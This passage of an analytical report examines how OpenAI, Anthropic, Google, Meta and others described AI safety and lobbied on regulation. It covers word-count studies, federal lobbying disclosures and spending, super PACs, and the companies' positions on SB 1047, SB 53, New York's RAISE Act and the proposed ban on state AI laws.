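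Wilfley and colleagues argue that OpenAI "increasingly omits an ethics vocabulary" and call this ethics-washing, the use of ethical language to protect a reputation without accepting real limits. Their counts from OpenAI's website do not support "increasingly", because OpenAI used "ethics" at most twice a year until 2023 and most often in 2024. OpenAI's research publications support the claim better, since the three that used the word most date from 2018 to 2020. But OpenAI wrote two of those with outside co-authors, who may have introduced the vocabulary.

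A claim of ethics-washing is also partly about a company's conduct, which word counts can't establish. The collection contains only what OpenAI still had online in 2025, so it would miss any articles the company had deleted and the original wording of any it had rewritten.

### Fourteen texts by executives and investors

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, hand-coded two texts each by seven technology executives and investors. The "doctrine" is an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. Predictions of an AI utopia count for it. Admissions of risk and proposals for solutions that don't rely on technology count against it. Each coded sentence is worth one or two points per code, and the totals are per 1,000 words:

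score = pro-technology points − opposing points

Suppose a 2,000-word text has six pro-technology sentences worth two points each and four worth one point. Its pro-technology total is (12 + 4) / 2 = 8. If its opposing total is 5, the text scores 3.

Five of the seven writers scored higher in their later text.

| Writer | Earlier text | Later text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Newspaper op-ed, July 2024 | Personal essay, September 2024 | Up |
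| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Speech on Anthropic's safety policy, November 2023 | Essay on AI's benefits, October 2024 | Up |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | Newspaper op-ed, January 2020 | Company blog post, February 2025 | Up |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Book chapter, September 2023 | Magazine article, January 2024 | Down |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | Blog post, June 2023 | Blog post, October 2023 | Up |
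| Vinod Khosla, investor | Blog post, September 2017 | Essay on his firm's website, September 2024 | Up |
| Hemant Taneja, investor | Book chapter, March 2018 | Book chapter, January 2022 | Down |

This is weak evidence of a general trend. A sign test shows how easily chance could produce it. If each writer were equally likely to move up or down, the probability that at least five of seven would move up is:

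(21 + 7 + 1) / 2<sup>7</sup> = 29/128 ≈ 0.23

The numerators are the number of ways exactly five, six or seven writers could move up. By chance alone, five or more of the seven would move up nearly one time in four. Even six out of seven would have missed the usual 5% threshold, since six or more would move up by chance about 6% of the time. Three of the four writers from AI companies moved up, and at least three would do so by chance about 31% of the time.

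The choice of texts is a bigger problem. Pérez-Urbina preferred two texts of different types from each writer, which helps show the range of a person's writing but makes change over time very hard to measure. The clearest example is Amodei's pair, a speech given at a summit on AI safety and an essay written to describe what AI could do for the world. His score rose even though his stated estimate of the risk of catastrophe stayed high.

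The texts' dates are also poorly suited to measuring change from 2023 to 2025, because none of the company leaders is represented by texts from both years. Altman's two texts are only two months apart, and Suleyman published both of his before he joined Microsoft. Pérez-Urbina warns that differences between texts may reflect their purpose and audience rather than a change in conviction, and treats the scores as a rough guide to which texts deserve closer reading. Pérez-Urbina reports no second coder, so readers can't tell how much the scores depend on one person's judgement.

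The score also measures faith in technology, which is different from a policy position. A person could expect AI to bring a utopia and still want the government to license it.

Pérez-Urbina also found that all 13 texts that acknowledged a risk then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that favoured technology. Pérez-Urbina treats this as a common tactic. It may be one, but most people who raise a problem also suggest an answer, and people who run technology companies will often suggest a technical one. Coding similar texts by industry critics would show how unusual the pattern is.

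The paper also notes that 18 of the 19 leading executives and investors it identifies did not sign the March 2023 letter demanding a six-month pause. It takes this as a sign that they had diverged from the concern about safety, an inference that is harder to defend because three of the 18, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, signed the statement on extinction risk two months later.

### Why safety words seem to vanish from the submissions

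OpenAI used "safe" and its variants 322 times on its website in the first seven months of 2025. But Platformer reported that the word "safety" appeared only once in OpenAI's March submission to the White House, once in Google's, never in Meta's, and in Anthropic's only in the name of the AI Safety Institute. Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that his partner works at Anthropic, concluded that the companies had heeded Vance's warning about "hand-wringing".

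The count for OpenAI is too low. OpenAI's submission uses "safety" at least three times, once in the institute's name and twice in a passage about international standards. Including "safe" and "safely", as Wilfley and colleagues did for the website, brings the total to at least six. The pattern is clearer in Google's submission, where the recommendations on investment, regulation and government purchasing do not contain "safety".

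The gap between 322 safety words and six may partly reflect the amount of text counted, since the 322 come from seven months of website articles and the six from a single submission. The website's actual rate is unknown, but if it averaged one safety word per 1,000 words, a 5,000-word submission would need only five to match it.

A higher count wouldn't be strong evidence either. Only one of the six uses, in OpenAI's support for technical standards that "help keep AI safe for everyone", clearly concerns a duty on developers. Two others concern governments using AI to keep people safe and agencies deploying it safely. In the passage on standards, OpenAI asks American officials to represent companies' interests and to encourage foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth safety and security policies", which is closer to asking for lighter rules abroad than for safer AI.

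Much of the remaining contrast is probably due to the different audiences. Customers and researchers read OpenAI's website partly to find out whether its products are safe, and the company has reason to describe its tests each time it releases a model. The submission went to officials who had made clear they wanted fewer burdens on the industry. OpenAI's policy writing on the website can sound much like the submission. For example, its post announcing the proposals, published the day it submitted them, opened with prosperity and "freedom of intelligence" (OpenAI, 2025). A total for the whole website combines posts like this with articles about product testing.

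The companies also described some of the same dangers in different terms. A search for "safety" would miss OpenAI's request for the government to coordinate standards for "safeguarding frontier models from national security risks". OpenAI also mentioned cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

Platformer gave no figures for 2023, so its counts can't show that the companies used the word less than before. Comparing OpenAI's submission with its 2023 comment to NTIA would be a much fairer test than comparing it with the website.

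## Federal lobbying disclosures

Federal law requires companies to disclose some of their private lobbying in quarterly reports called LD-2s, whereas they choose what to publish about their policy positions. OpenAI and Anthropic both spent far more on lobbying in 2025 than in 2023. Their filings roughly show which subjects they lobbied on, but not whether they wanted more regulation or less.

### What a lobbying report contains

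OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), for example, lists expenses of $890,000 for the last quarter of 2025. Filers estimate this figure in good faith and round it to the nearest $10,000. OpenAI chose three codes from a standard list of general issues: computer industry, copyright, and science and technology. Under each code, a filer describes the specific issues in its own words, names the lobbyists who worked on them and lists the parts of government they contacted. In its first entry, OpenAI wrote "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright", named four lobbyists and listed both houses of Congress, the White House Office and the Departments of Commerce and Labor.

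Filers do not have to report how much they spent on each issue, so OpenAI could have spent most or almost none of the $890,000 on copyright. Some websites assume a breakdown. Congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC*, for instance, divides each filing's amount evenly among the issues it lists. Applying that rule to OpenAI's three issue codes would give about $297,000 for copyright, regardless of what OpenAI actually spent on it.

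The Lobbying Disclosure Act doesn't cover a lot of political work. It exempts testimony to Congress and replies to published requests for comment, so Altman's Senate appearances and the AI Action Plan submissions do not count as lobbying contacts. People who spend less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying don't count as lobbyists, so disclosures will rarely name a chief executive who visits the White House. They also omit advertising, public relations, much strategic advice and most lobbying of state governments. A company may report under tax-law definitions that include some state lobbying, but Anthropic uses the Act's definitions.

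These gaps matter especially for 2023. OpenAI registered to lobby in October of that year, according to Ithildin's *OpenAI*, an unofficial compilation of public records. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency more than four months earlier, so OpenAI's most ambitious request for regulation does not appear in its lobbying reports.

### Spending from 2023 to 2026

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
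|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $0.26m (last quarter only) | $1.76m | $2.99m | $2.22m |
| Anthropic | $0.21m or $0.28m | $0.72m | $3.13m | $3.53m |
| Google | Over $10m | Less than in 2025 | $6.8m, April to September | $6.5m |
| Meta | Over $10m | Less than in 2025 | $19.6m, January to September | $13.1m |
| Microsoft | Over $10m | Slightly more than in 2025 | $2.0m, July to September | About $5m |

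The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from the companies' own quarterly reports, except for Anthropic's 2023 total. Legilist, a website that tabulates filings, lists Anthropic's reports, and Ithildin lists OpenAI's. OpenAI's reported spending for 2023 to 2025 adds up to $5.01 million, which matches the total given by the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence.

The 2023 entries for the three larger companies use data from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics. The data appeared in a news article that the forum user Espiritdescali reposted. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) compares 2025 with 2024. In both sources, the Google figure is for its parent company, Alphabet.

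OpenAI's 2023 lobbying figure covers only one quarter, so the almost sevenfold increase from 2023 to 2024 overstates the growth in its spending. At that quarter's rate, full-year spending in 2023 would have been $1.04 million, and the increase to 2024 would have been 69%.

Meta already spent heavily on lobbying and has not increased its spending much lately. It spent $8 million in the first quarter of 2025 and $5.8 million in the second (Axios, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out*, 2025), then another $5.8 million in the third (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports $5.9 million for the third quarter of 2026, which brings Meta's total for the first nine months of that year to $19.0 million, slightly less than in the same months of 2025. Google and Microsoft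 also spent about as much in the first half of 2026 as in earlier years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report.

Most of the growth was therefore at OpenAI and Anthropic, but even their totals are small for companies of their size. OpenAI spent $2.99 million on lobbying in 2025, a tiny amount compared with the $500 billion Stargate project. In Quek's experiments, a small sunk cost did not make a signal more credible.

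### Why published totals differ

Published totals for 2023 lobbying spending differ even though they are based on the same public filings. For OpenAI, *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025), which uses OpenSecrets data, gives $260,000, while PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) repeats a Financial Times figure of $380,000.

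Double counting probably explains the $120,000 gap. OpenAI also hired outside firms, including DLA Piper and Akin Gump, which file their own reports and list OpenAI's fees as income. The Act requires a company with its own lobbyists to report its total lobbying expenses, which should already include those fees, so adding the firms' income to OpenAI's $260,000 counts them twice. The size of the gap fits this explanation, because Ithildin puts DLA Piper's fees at $50,000 to $90,000 a quarter and Akin Gump's at $80,000.

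Switching from one method to the other can distort a trend. The Financial Times reported $1.8 million for OpenAI in the first half of 2025, but OpenAI's own reports for those months total $1.18 million. A year later the newspaper reported $2.22 million for the first half of 2026, which matches OpenAI's reports. The newspaper's two figures show a rise of 23%, while OpenAI's reports show a rise of 88%.

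The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* probably makes the same mistake for Anthropic. It puts the company's spending from 2023 to 2025 at just over $5.1 million, which matches the sum of the $3.85 million in Anthropic's own reports and the roughly $1.25 million in fees that the article lists for outside firms.

Of the two totals given for Anthropic's lobbying in 2023, $210,000 and $280,000, the lower one probably leaves out a firm or a quarter. Anthropic's *Lobbying Registration* (2024) took effect on 19 March 2024, so any 2023 total has to come from outside firms' reports, and the difference can't be due to counting a company report twice.

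Three other details can change a total:

- **Amendments.** Anthropic reported $910,000 for the second quarter of 2025 and later amended it to $920,000. Someone who added both reports would overstate its 2025 spending by 29%.
- **Subsidiaries.** For the first quarter of 2026, Munis (2026), in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*, gives $4.13 million for Alphabet, which files through several subsidiaries. Google's own figure was $2.9 million.
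- **Rounding.** Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) calculates a rise of 344% from $360,000 to $1.6 million. With the unrounded figure of $1.56 million, the rise is 333%.

The choice of starting quarter matters much more. The Washington Examiner reports that Anthropic's spending rose by 511% "over the course of" Trump's second term, from $180,000 to $1.1 million, but the $180,000 is for the first quarter of 2024, when Biden was president. The table shows four ways to describe Anthropic's growth up to the last quarter of 2025.

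| Starting quarter | Start | End | What is counted | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | $180,000 | $1.1m | Company and outside firms | 6.1 times |
| Early 2024 | $100,000 | $840,000 | Company's own reports | 8.4 times |
| Early 2025 | $360,000 | $1.1m | Own report at the start, both at the end | 3.1 times |
| Early 2025 | $360,000 | $840,000 | Company's own reports | 2.3 times |

The second line is accurate but starts from an unusually low base, because Anthropic registered its own lobbyists less than two weeks before the base quarter ended. The third line is wrong because its two figures cover different things. The last line is the best measure of growth under Trump.

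### The issues and bills OpenAI and Anthropic listed

By early 2024, an outside firm working for OpenAI had listed four bills, which ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records:

- the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which would have made developers of the highest-impact systems certify that they met federal standards;
- the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, on misleading AI-generated material about candidates;
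- the CREATE AI Act, which would have given researchers shared computing power;
- the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, on how federal agencies handle AI risks.

OpenAI's own report for the last quarter of 2025 names no bills and lists AI, copyright, cybersecurity, privacy, and cloud computing and infrastructure. Part of the difference comes from comparing an outside firm's filing with the company's own. But Ithildin notes that OpenAI's own 2024 reports named bills, including the elections bill and the NO FAKES Act, which covers AI imitations of people's voices and faces, so the company's reporting had become vaguer. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires filers to give bill numbers as far as practicable.

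All four safety bills had expired in January 2025, at the end of the two-year Congress, so their absence from the filing does not show that OpenAI had lost interest in such legislation. The filing's term "artificial intelligence" could cover any successor bills, as well as state laws. OpenAI had put preemption first in its March 2025 submission, and Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December. OpenAI reported contact with the White House Office that quarter but did not mention state laws, so the filing does not show whether it lobbied for the order.

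Anthropic's entries are much more specific. Its report for the third quarter of 2025 covered export controls, permits for data centres, research funding and AI safety governance, according to Legis1, a site that summarises filings. For the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed over a dozen subjects, including AI legislation and standards, chip exports, energy, health care, the workforce and the Defense Department's "acceptable use policy", the main issue in its dispute with Anthropic. The company also named several bills, including the AI OVERWATCH Act (export controls) and the KIDS Act (children's online safety).

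Anthropic entered almost the same list under three codes: computer industry, science and technology, and defence. A program that counted mentions would therefore count export controls three times, which might overstate Anthropic's interest in them threefold.

These subjects fit what both companies had asked for in public. In their March 2025 submissions, Anthropic pressed for export controls and energy, and OpenAI for copyright exemptions and infrastructure. This match is some evidence that the submissions reflected real priorities, but it is weak evidence of a change since 2023, because a company can list the same subject in both years while reversing its position.

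### Public Citizen's count of AI lobbyists

*Generative Influence*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), searched the House of Representatives' lobbying data from 2020 to 2025 for AI, autonomous vehicles and data centres, including variants of those words, and for a handful of other terms, such as "large language model" and "facial recognition". It found that 3,570 people lobbied on at least one of these subjects in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists. About 90% of them were counted because a filing explicitly mentioned AI.

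The number stayed at about 1,300 from 2020 to 2022, then rose by 66% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 15% in 2025. The steepest rise came in 2023, when company leaders were asking Congress for regulation, and well before most of them asked for less of it.

Counting people gives equal weight to a hospital's lobbyist who mentioned AI once and a lobbyist who worked on nothing else. Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that the search misses lobbying on data centres that filers described only as "energy infrastructure". To capture how busy lobbyists were, they also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. They found 6,110 pairings in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022, and 82% of them involved companies or their trade groups. Microsoft had 63 AI lobbyists, Meta 55 and Google 45, though these lobbyists may also have worked on other subjects.

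Tanglis and O'Grady's data can't establish their claim that the surge has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Congress often fails to pass laws for reasons other than lobbying, and some of the lobbyists they counted worked for clients that wanted regulation.

The number of organisations counted as lobbying on AI depends on the search terms used. OpenSecrets searched for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" and found 458 organisations in 2023 and 648 in 2024, while Public Citizen's broader search found 594 and 821 in the same years. The news article that reported the OpenSecrets numbers gave the increase as 141%, but it is 41%.

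Dollar estimates are even less precise. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts lobbying firms' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025. An earlier Bloomberg Government analysis, *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), explains that filers don't divide their income by issue, so some of the money it counted may have paid for other work. Its search terms included "robotics" and "smart glasses".

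### Trade associations and super PACs

A company can also lobby through a trade association, which files under its own name. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier. Members' own filings don't identify any of this as the coalition's lobbying, and a reader can't tell which member asked for what. Journalists sometimes fail to distinguish trade associations' spending from the companies' own. Munis attributes $20 million of lobbying in that quarter to 11 technology companies, but the figure comes from Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), which also counted the companies' trade associations.

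The LD-2 does not cover election spending, which is larger than lobbying spending. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Major AI players had put almost $200 million into them by April 2026, according to a campaign-finance expert at Issue One whom Munis quotes.

Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposes candidates who want strict AI rules. The Revolving Door Project reports that it had spent over $15 million in Democratic races through one affiliate and $8 million in Republican races through another. More than $8 million went towards defeating Alex Bores, who ran for Congress in New York on an AI safety platform and lost the Democratic primary by just over 4,000 votes.

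Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). By September 2026, the group had given $3 million to a committee that supported Bores and had spent little of the rest. Issue One (2025) reported that Meta pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to two super PACs of its own.

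Anthropic's $40 million is more than five times what it reported spending on federal lobbying from the start of 2024 to June 2026. The $40 million is also better evidence of the company's policy position than its lobbying total, because it went to one side of a dispute over regulation. Brockman's donations are weaker evidence of OpenAI's position because they came from an executive rather than the company.

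### More lobbying without a clear direction

Growth in lobbying spending does not measure opposition to regulation. Anthropic increased its lobbying spending by 335% in 2025 and OpenAI by 70%, but the Washington Examiner reports that OpenAI and Google pushed for the 2025 proposal to block state AI laws, while Anthropic opposed it. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent 61% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and notes that companies' stances vary.

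Lobbying spending is a better measure of a company's attention to Washington than of its policy positions, and that attention may have little to do with safety rules. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026. By then Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over how the armed forces could use its models, and in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took them offline, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Any company in that position would have hired more lobbyists, whatever its views on licensing.

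The money also pays for a team that Anthropic can keep using after one dispute ends, lobbying on a Pentagon contract one month and a safety bill the next. Three of the seven lobbyists in its report for early 2026 were new, and the team included former aides to both Democrats and Republicans.

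## Positions on specific state and federal bills

Letters to legislators and governors usually show which side a company took on a bill, which lobbying reports leave out. They also test a company's general call for regulation better than another speech would, because the company has to accept the rules in the bill or say what is wrong with them. State bills are an imperfect test, since a company may object to one only because a state wrote it, so the company's reasons matter as much as its position.

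### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) later summarised the bill's requirements. Before training a model, developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence. For the cheapest model covered, those limits would have been $10 million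 and $30 million.

This was milder than the licence Altman proposed in 2023, because developers would have judged the risk themselves and released their models without needing approval.

OpenAI opposed the bill anyway. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies are best equipped to handle the national security questions that frontier models raise, and that "a patchwork of state laws" would do less for innovation than one set of federal policies. It said states should deal with matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

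Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing the safety plans but not to the plans, tests or audits themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025), a table of companies' positions, lists third-party evaluations and incident reporting among OpenAI's objections, but OpenAI's letter mentions neither.

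OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 didn't contradict its earlier support for federal licensing, since it objected to a state being in charge. If that was its only objection, it should have accepted a similar federal law. But the three bills in Congress it said it supported were about backing the AI Safety Institute, sharing research computing and teaching people about AI. By OpenAI's own descriptions, none of them would have restricted a developer. Seven months later it asked the federal government for a voluntary partnership, so state control was probably not its only objection.

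Supporters of the bill answered that Congress wasn't going to act. Wiener said he would support a federal law, but that Congress had been slow to regulate technology (Fortune, 2024). He also warned that Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's executive order (The Markup, *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, 2024). OpenAI had cited that order as one of the existing federal efforts on AI risk. Trump revoked it five months after OpenAI's letter, as Wiener had warned could happen.

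Both sides also cited the companies' White House commitments. CalMatters (2024) reported that Wiener described SB 1047 as a way to write into law the safety testing that companies had already promised. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), written for a coalition of trade groups, cited the same promises as a sign that its members wanted a national approach. Wiener understated how much his bill added, including audits and fines. The coalition's argument was weaker, because nobody enforced the commitments, which made them a poor substitute for a national law.

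Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta argued that it would discourage developers from publishing their models, because they might be held responsible for how others used them. Microsoft also sent lawmakers a long letter, and The Markup groups the company with the bill's opponents. Musk, by contrast, called it "a tough call" but said California should probably pass the bill, even though xAI would probably have had to comply with it.

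### Anthropic's amendments

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it did not support SB 1047 as written but would if legislators made all of its proposed changes. It mainly objected to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a company over an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so a state agency might well require the wrong ones. It wanted companies to write and publish their own safety plans, be truthful about whether they followed them, and share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

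Legislators accepted many of the changes and rejected others. On 21 August, the day OpenAI declared its opposition, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was "not certain of this". The company was still concerned about how the state would supervise auditors and about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred.

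Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic objected to particular provisions and proposed wording it could accept, which makes its support for regulation more credible. But its letters show that it had softened since 2023, when it asked for mandatory outside red teaming and a power to halt dangerous deployments. In July 2024 it wanted the state not to regulate the contents of safety plans, and to intervene before a disaster only if a company was dishonest or failed to carry out its plan, or if a catastrophe was imminent. It argued that the science was immature, a reason that would apply equally to a federal rule.

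Anthropic expected that stricter rules might make sense "in as little as 2-3 years". Amodei proposed compulsory testing, audits and speed limits in November 2026, a little over two years later, which roughly matches the company's estimate.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. OpenAI had wanted the veto, but Newsom disagreed with its main argument. He rejected the claim that California had no role in regulating national security risks, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

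### The proposed federal ban on state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to add a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a large budget bill. The House version would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that specifically regulated AI, and it contained no federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lobbied against the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in the New York Times that states should keep the power to set transparency and safety standards. This is fairly strong evidence of what Anthropic wanted, since the position put the company at odds with the Trump administration.

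The institute records OpenAI, Google and Meta as supporters of federal preemption, largely because of their submissions in March 2025. Those submissions came before the budget proposal, and a company could want a single national framework without wanting ten years without AI rules. However, the Washington Examiner reported that OpenAI and Google pushed for the proposal itself. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that, after the proposal failed, all three companies were preparing to lobby the White House and Congress again. The institute found no public position from xAI, and its table leaves out Microsoft.

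The ban on state AI rules directly tested the argument that federal rules should replace a patchwork of state ones. A company that held this view could have made its support for the ban depend on Congress passing federal rules first.

### California's SB 53

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was much narrower. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report on the risks of each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer subject to these duties.

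SB 53 looks a lot like what Anthropic had asked for a year earlier.

| Subject | SB 1047 | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must meet state standards | Company chooses the contents | Company mostly chooses the contents |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | State acts only if catastrophe is imminent | No ban |
| Outside audits | Compulsory | Not requested | None |
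| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees and contractors | Employees | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Liability for a catastrophe | Clarified and linked to the safety plan | Linked to the safety plan | No new liability |

The last row shows the main difference. Anthropic had called shared liability the core of its 2024 proposal, and SB 53 has no such provision. In amendments dated 5 September 2025, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three days later.

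Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 was useful to Wiener, but the company said it already did most of what the bill required, so complying would take little extra work. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to support the bill, which would hold its rivals to the same disclosure rules. It warned that without SB 53, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programmes. Still, it asked for more than it got, including more detail about companies' tests and a power for regulators to update the rules.

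Anthropic also wrote that frontier safety was "best addressed at the federal level". This was only a small change from its August 2024 letter, in which it said that federal rules might be best in theory but that it doubted Congress would act in time. Both times, it gave that doubt as its reason for supporting a state law. The Future of Life Institute, however, describes the later statement in a November 2025 update as a departure from the company's earlier support for state action.

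On 11 August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane, asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Lehane argued that this would avoid duplication and that federal experts could run tests "that a state simply cannot do".

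He had a point about the tests, but signing a code doesn't prove that a company follows it, and a company can leave a voluntary agreement with a federal agency. California would have had little left to enforce. SB 53 does let the state accept federal incident reporting rules in place of its own, but only if they are at least as strict.

Lehane's proposal also fits poorly with OpenAI's reasoning in 2024. If national security made frontier models a matter for the US government, it is odd to let companies meet California's requirements by following a European code. The two letters are easier to reconcile if OpenAI's main concern was having to follow several sets of rules.

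### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required large developers to have a safety plan and report serious incidents. The version that passed was tougher than SB 53 in giving companies 72 hours to report an incident and in setting fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But it didn't require a separate transparency report for each model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes.

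Most of the public opposition to the RAISE Act came from trade groups rather than the frontier companies themselves. Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which both have ties to Google and Meta, argued that the bill was too broad and could conflict with federal policy. The AI Alliance, another group linked to Meta, also objected. The Future of Life Institute lists no position on the bill for OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The bill is therefore weaker evidence of individual companies' positions than either California bill.

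### Why two trackers disagree

The table below keeps companies' own statements apart from those of trade groups.

| Company | SB 1047 | Blocking state laws, 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Supported | Asked for other frameworks to count | None found |
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Opposed | Endorsed | No formal position found |
| Google | Opposed | Supported | Trade groups opposed | Trade groups opposed |
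| Meta | Opposed | Supported | Trade group opposed unless amended | Trade groups opposed |
| Microsoft | Critical letter | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | Musk supported | None found | None found | None found |

OpenAI's position on SB 53 is the hardest to classify. The Future of Life Institute records "No public stance" and lists OpenAI's letter to Newsom under preemption instead. AI Lab Watch, a website founded by Zach Stein-Perlman that tracks AI companies' safety practices, records OpenAI as opposing the bill.

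Coders disagree about OpenAI's position on SB 53 because Lehane's letter for the company never mentioned the bill. A coder who counts only explicit positions has to record "no public stance". The official register of supporters and opponents is consistent with that, since it lists Anthropic in support and doesn't list OpenAI. A coder who considers the letter's purpose might record opposition, because Lehane wrote while SB 53 was before the legislature, referred to requirements "being contemplated in California", and made a proposal that would have exempted OpenAI from most of them.

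"Sought an exemption, no position on passage" would be a more accurate label for OpenAI's position on SB 53 than opposition or silence. OpenAI didn't ask Newsom to veto the bill, and California could have passed it and also adopted the exemption Lehane proposed. But if a tracker offers only support, opposition and silence, opposition is closest to what OpenAI was trying to achieve.

The trackers also disagree about Anthropic's August 2024 letter. The Future of Life Institute calls it cautious support, while AI Lab Watch calls the company neutral on the final bill. Anthropic had said the bill was probably better than nothing but had not asked Newsom to sign it.

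Trade groups make companies' positions even harder to code. For SB 53, the Future of Life Institute counts the opposition of TechNet, which represents Google, as evidence of Google's position. It gives Meta "no public stance", even though CCIA, whose members include Meta, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. For RAISE, the institute did count CCIA's opposition as Meta's, and applying the same rule to SB 53 would have changed Meta's entry.

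Treating a trade group's position as that of its members could also mislead, because a member may disagree with the group. Meta belongs to CCIA, which objected to SB 53, but Meta called the bill a step in the right direction after it passed the legislature. Ignoring trade groups, on the other hand, could lead to the conclusion that a company had no view. An earlier analysis of SB 1047 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists 19 organisations in opposition but no frontier AI company, so anyone who relied on it would have missed the letters from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The best solution is to record trade group positions in a separate column and note which companies belong to each group.

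Even careful tracking will miss private lobbying. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reported in September 2025 that the industry was making its case against the bill mostly in Wiener's office, where it complained about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. The public record therefore probably understates the opposition.

### Positions on state laws in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI was supporting some state laws. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With 'Reverse Federalism' Strategy*, which draws on a Politico report, says that OpenAI eventually endorsed California's law and then backed an Illinois bill that would require frontier companies to undergo audits. Lehane calls the strategy "reverse federalism". If enough states pass similar laws, the result is close to a national standard, which Congress had repeatedly tried and failed to create by blocking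 state laws.

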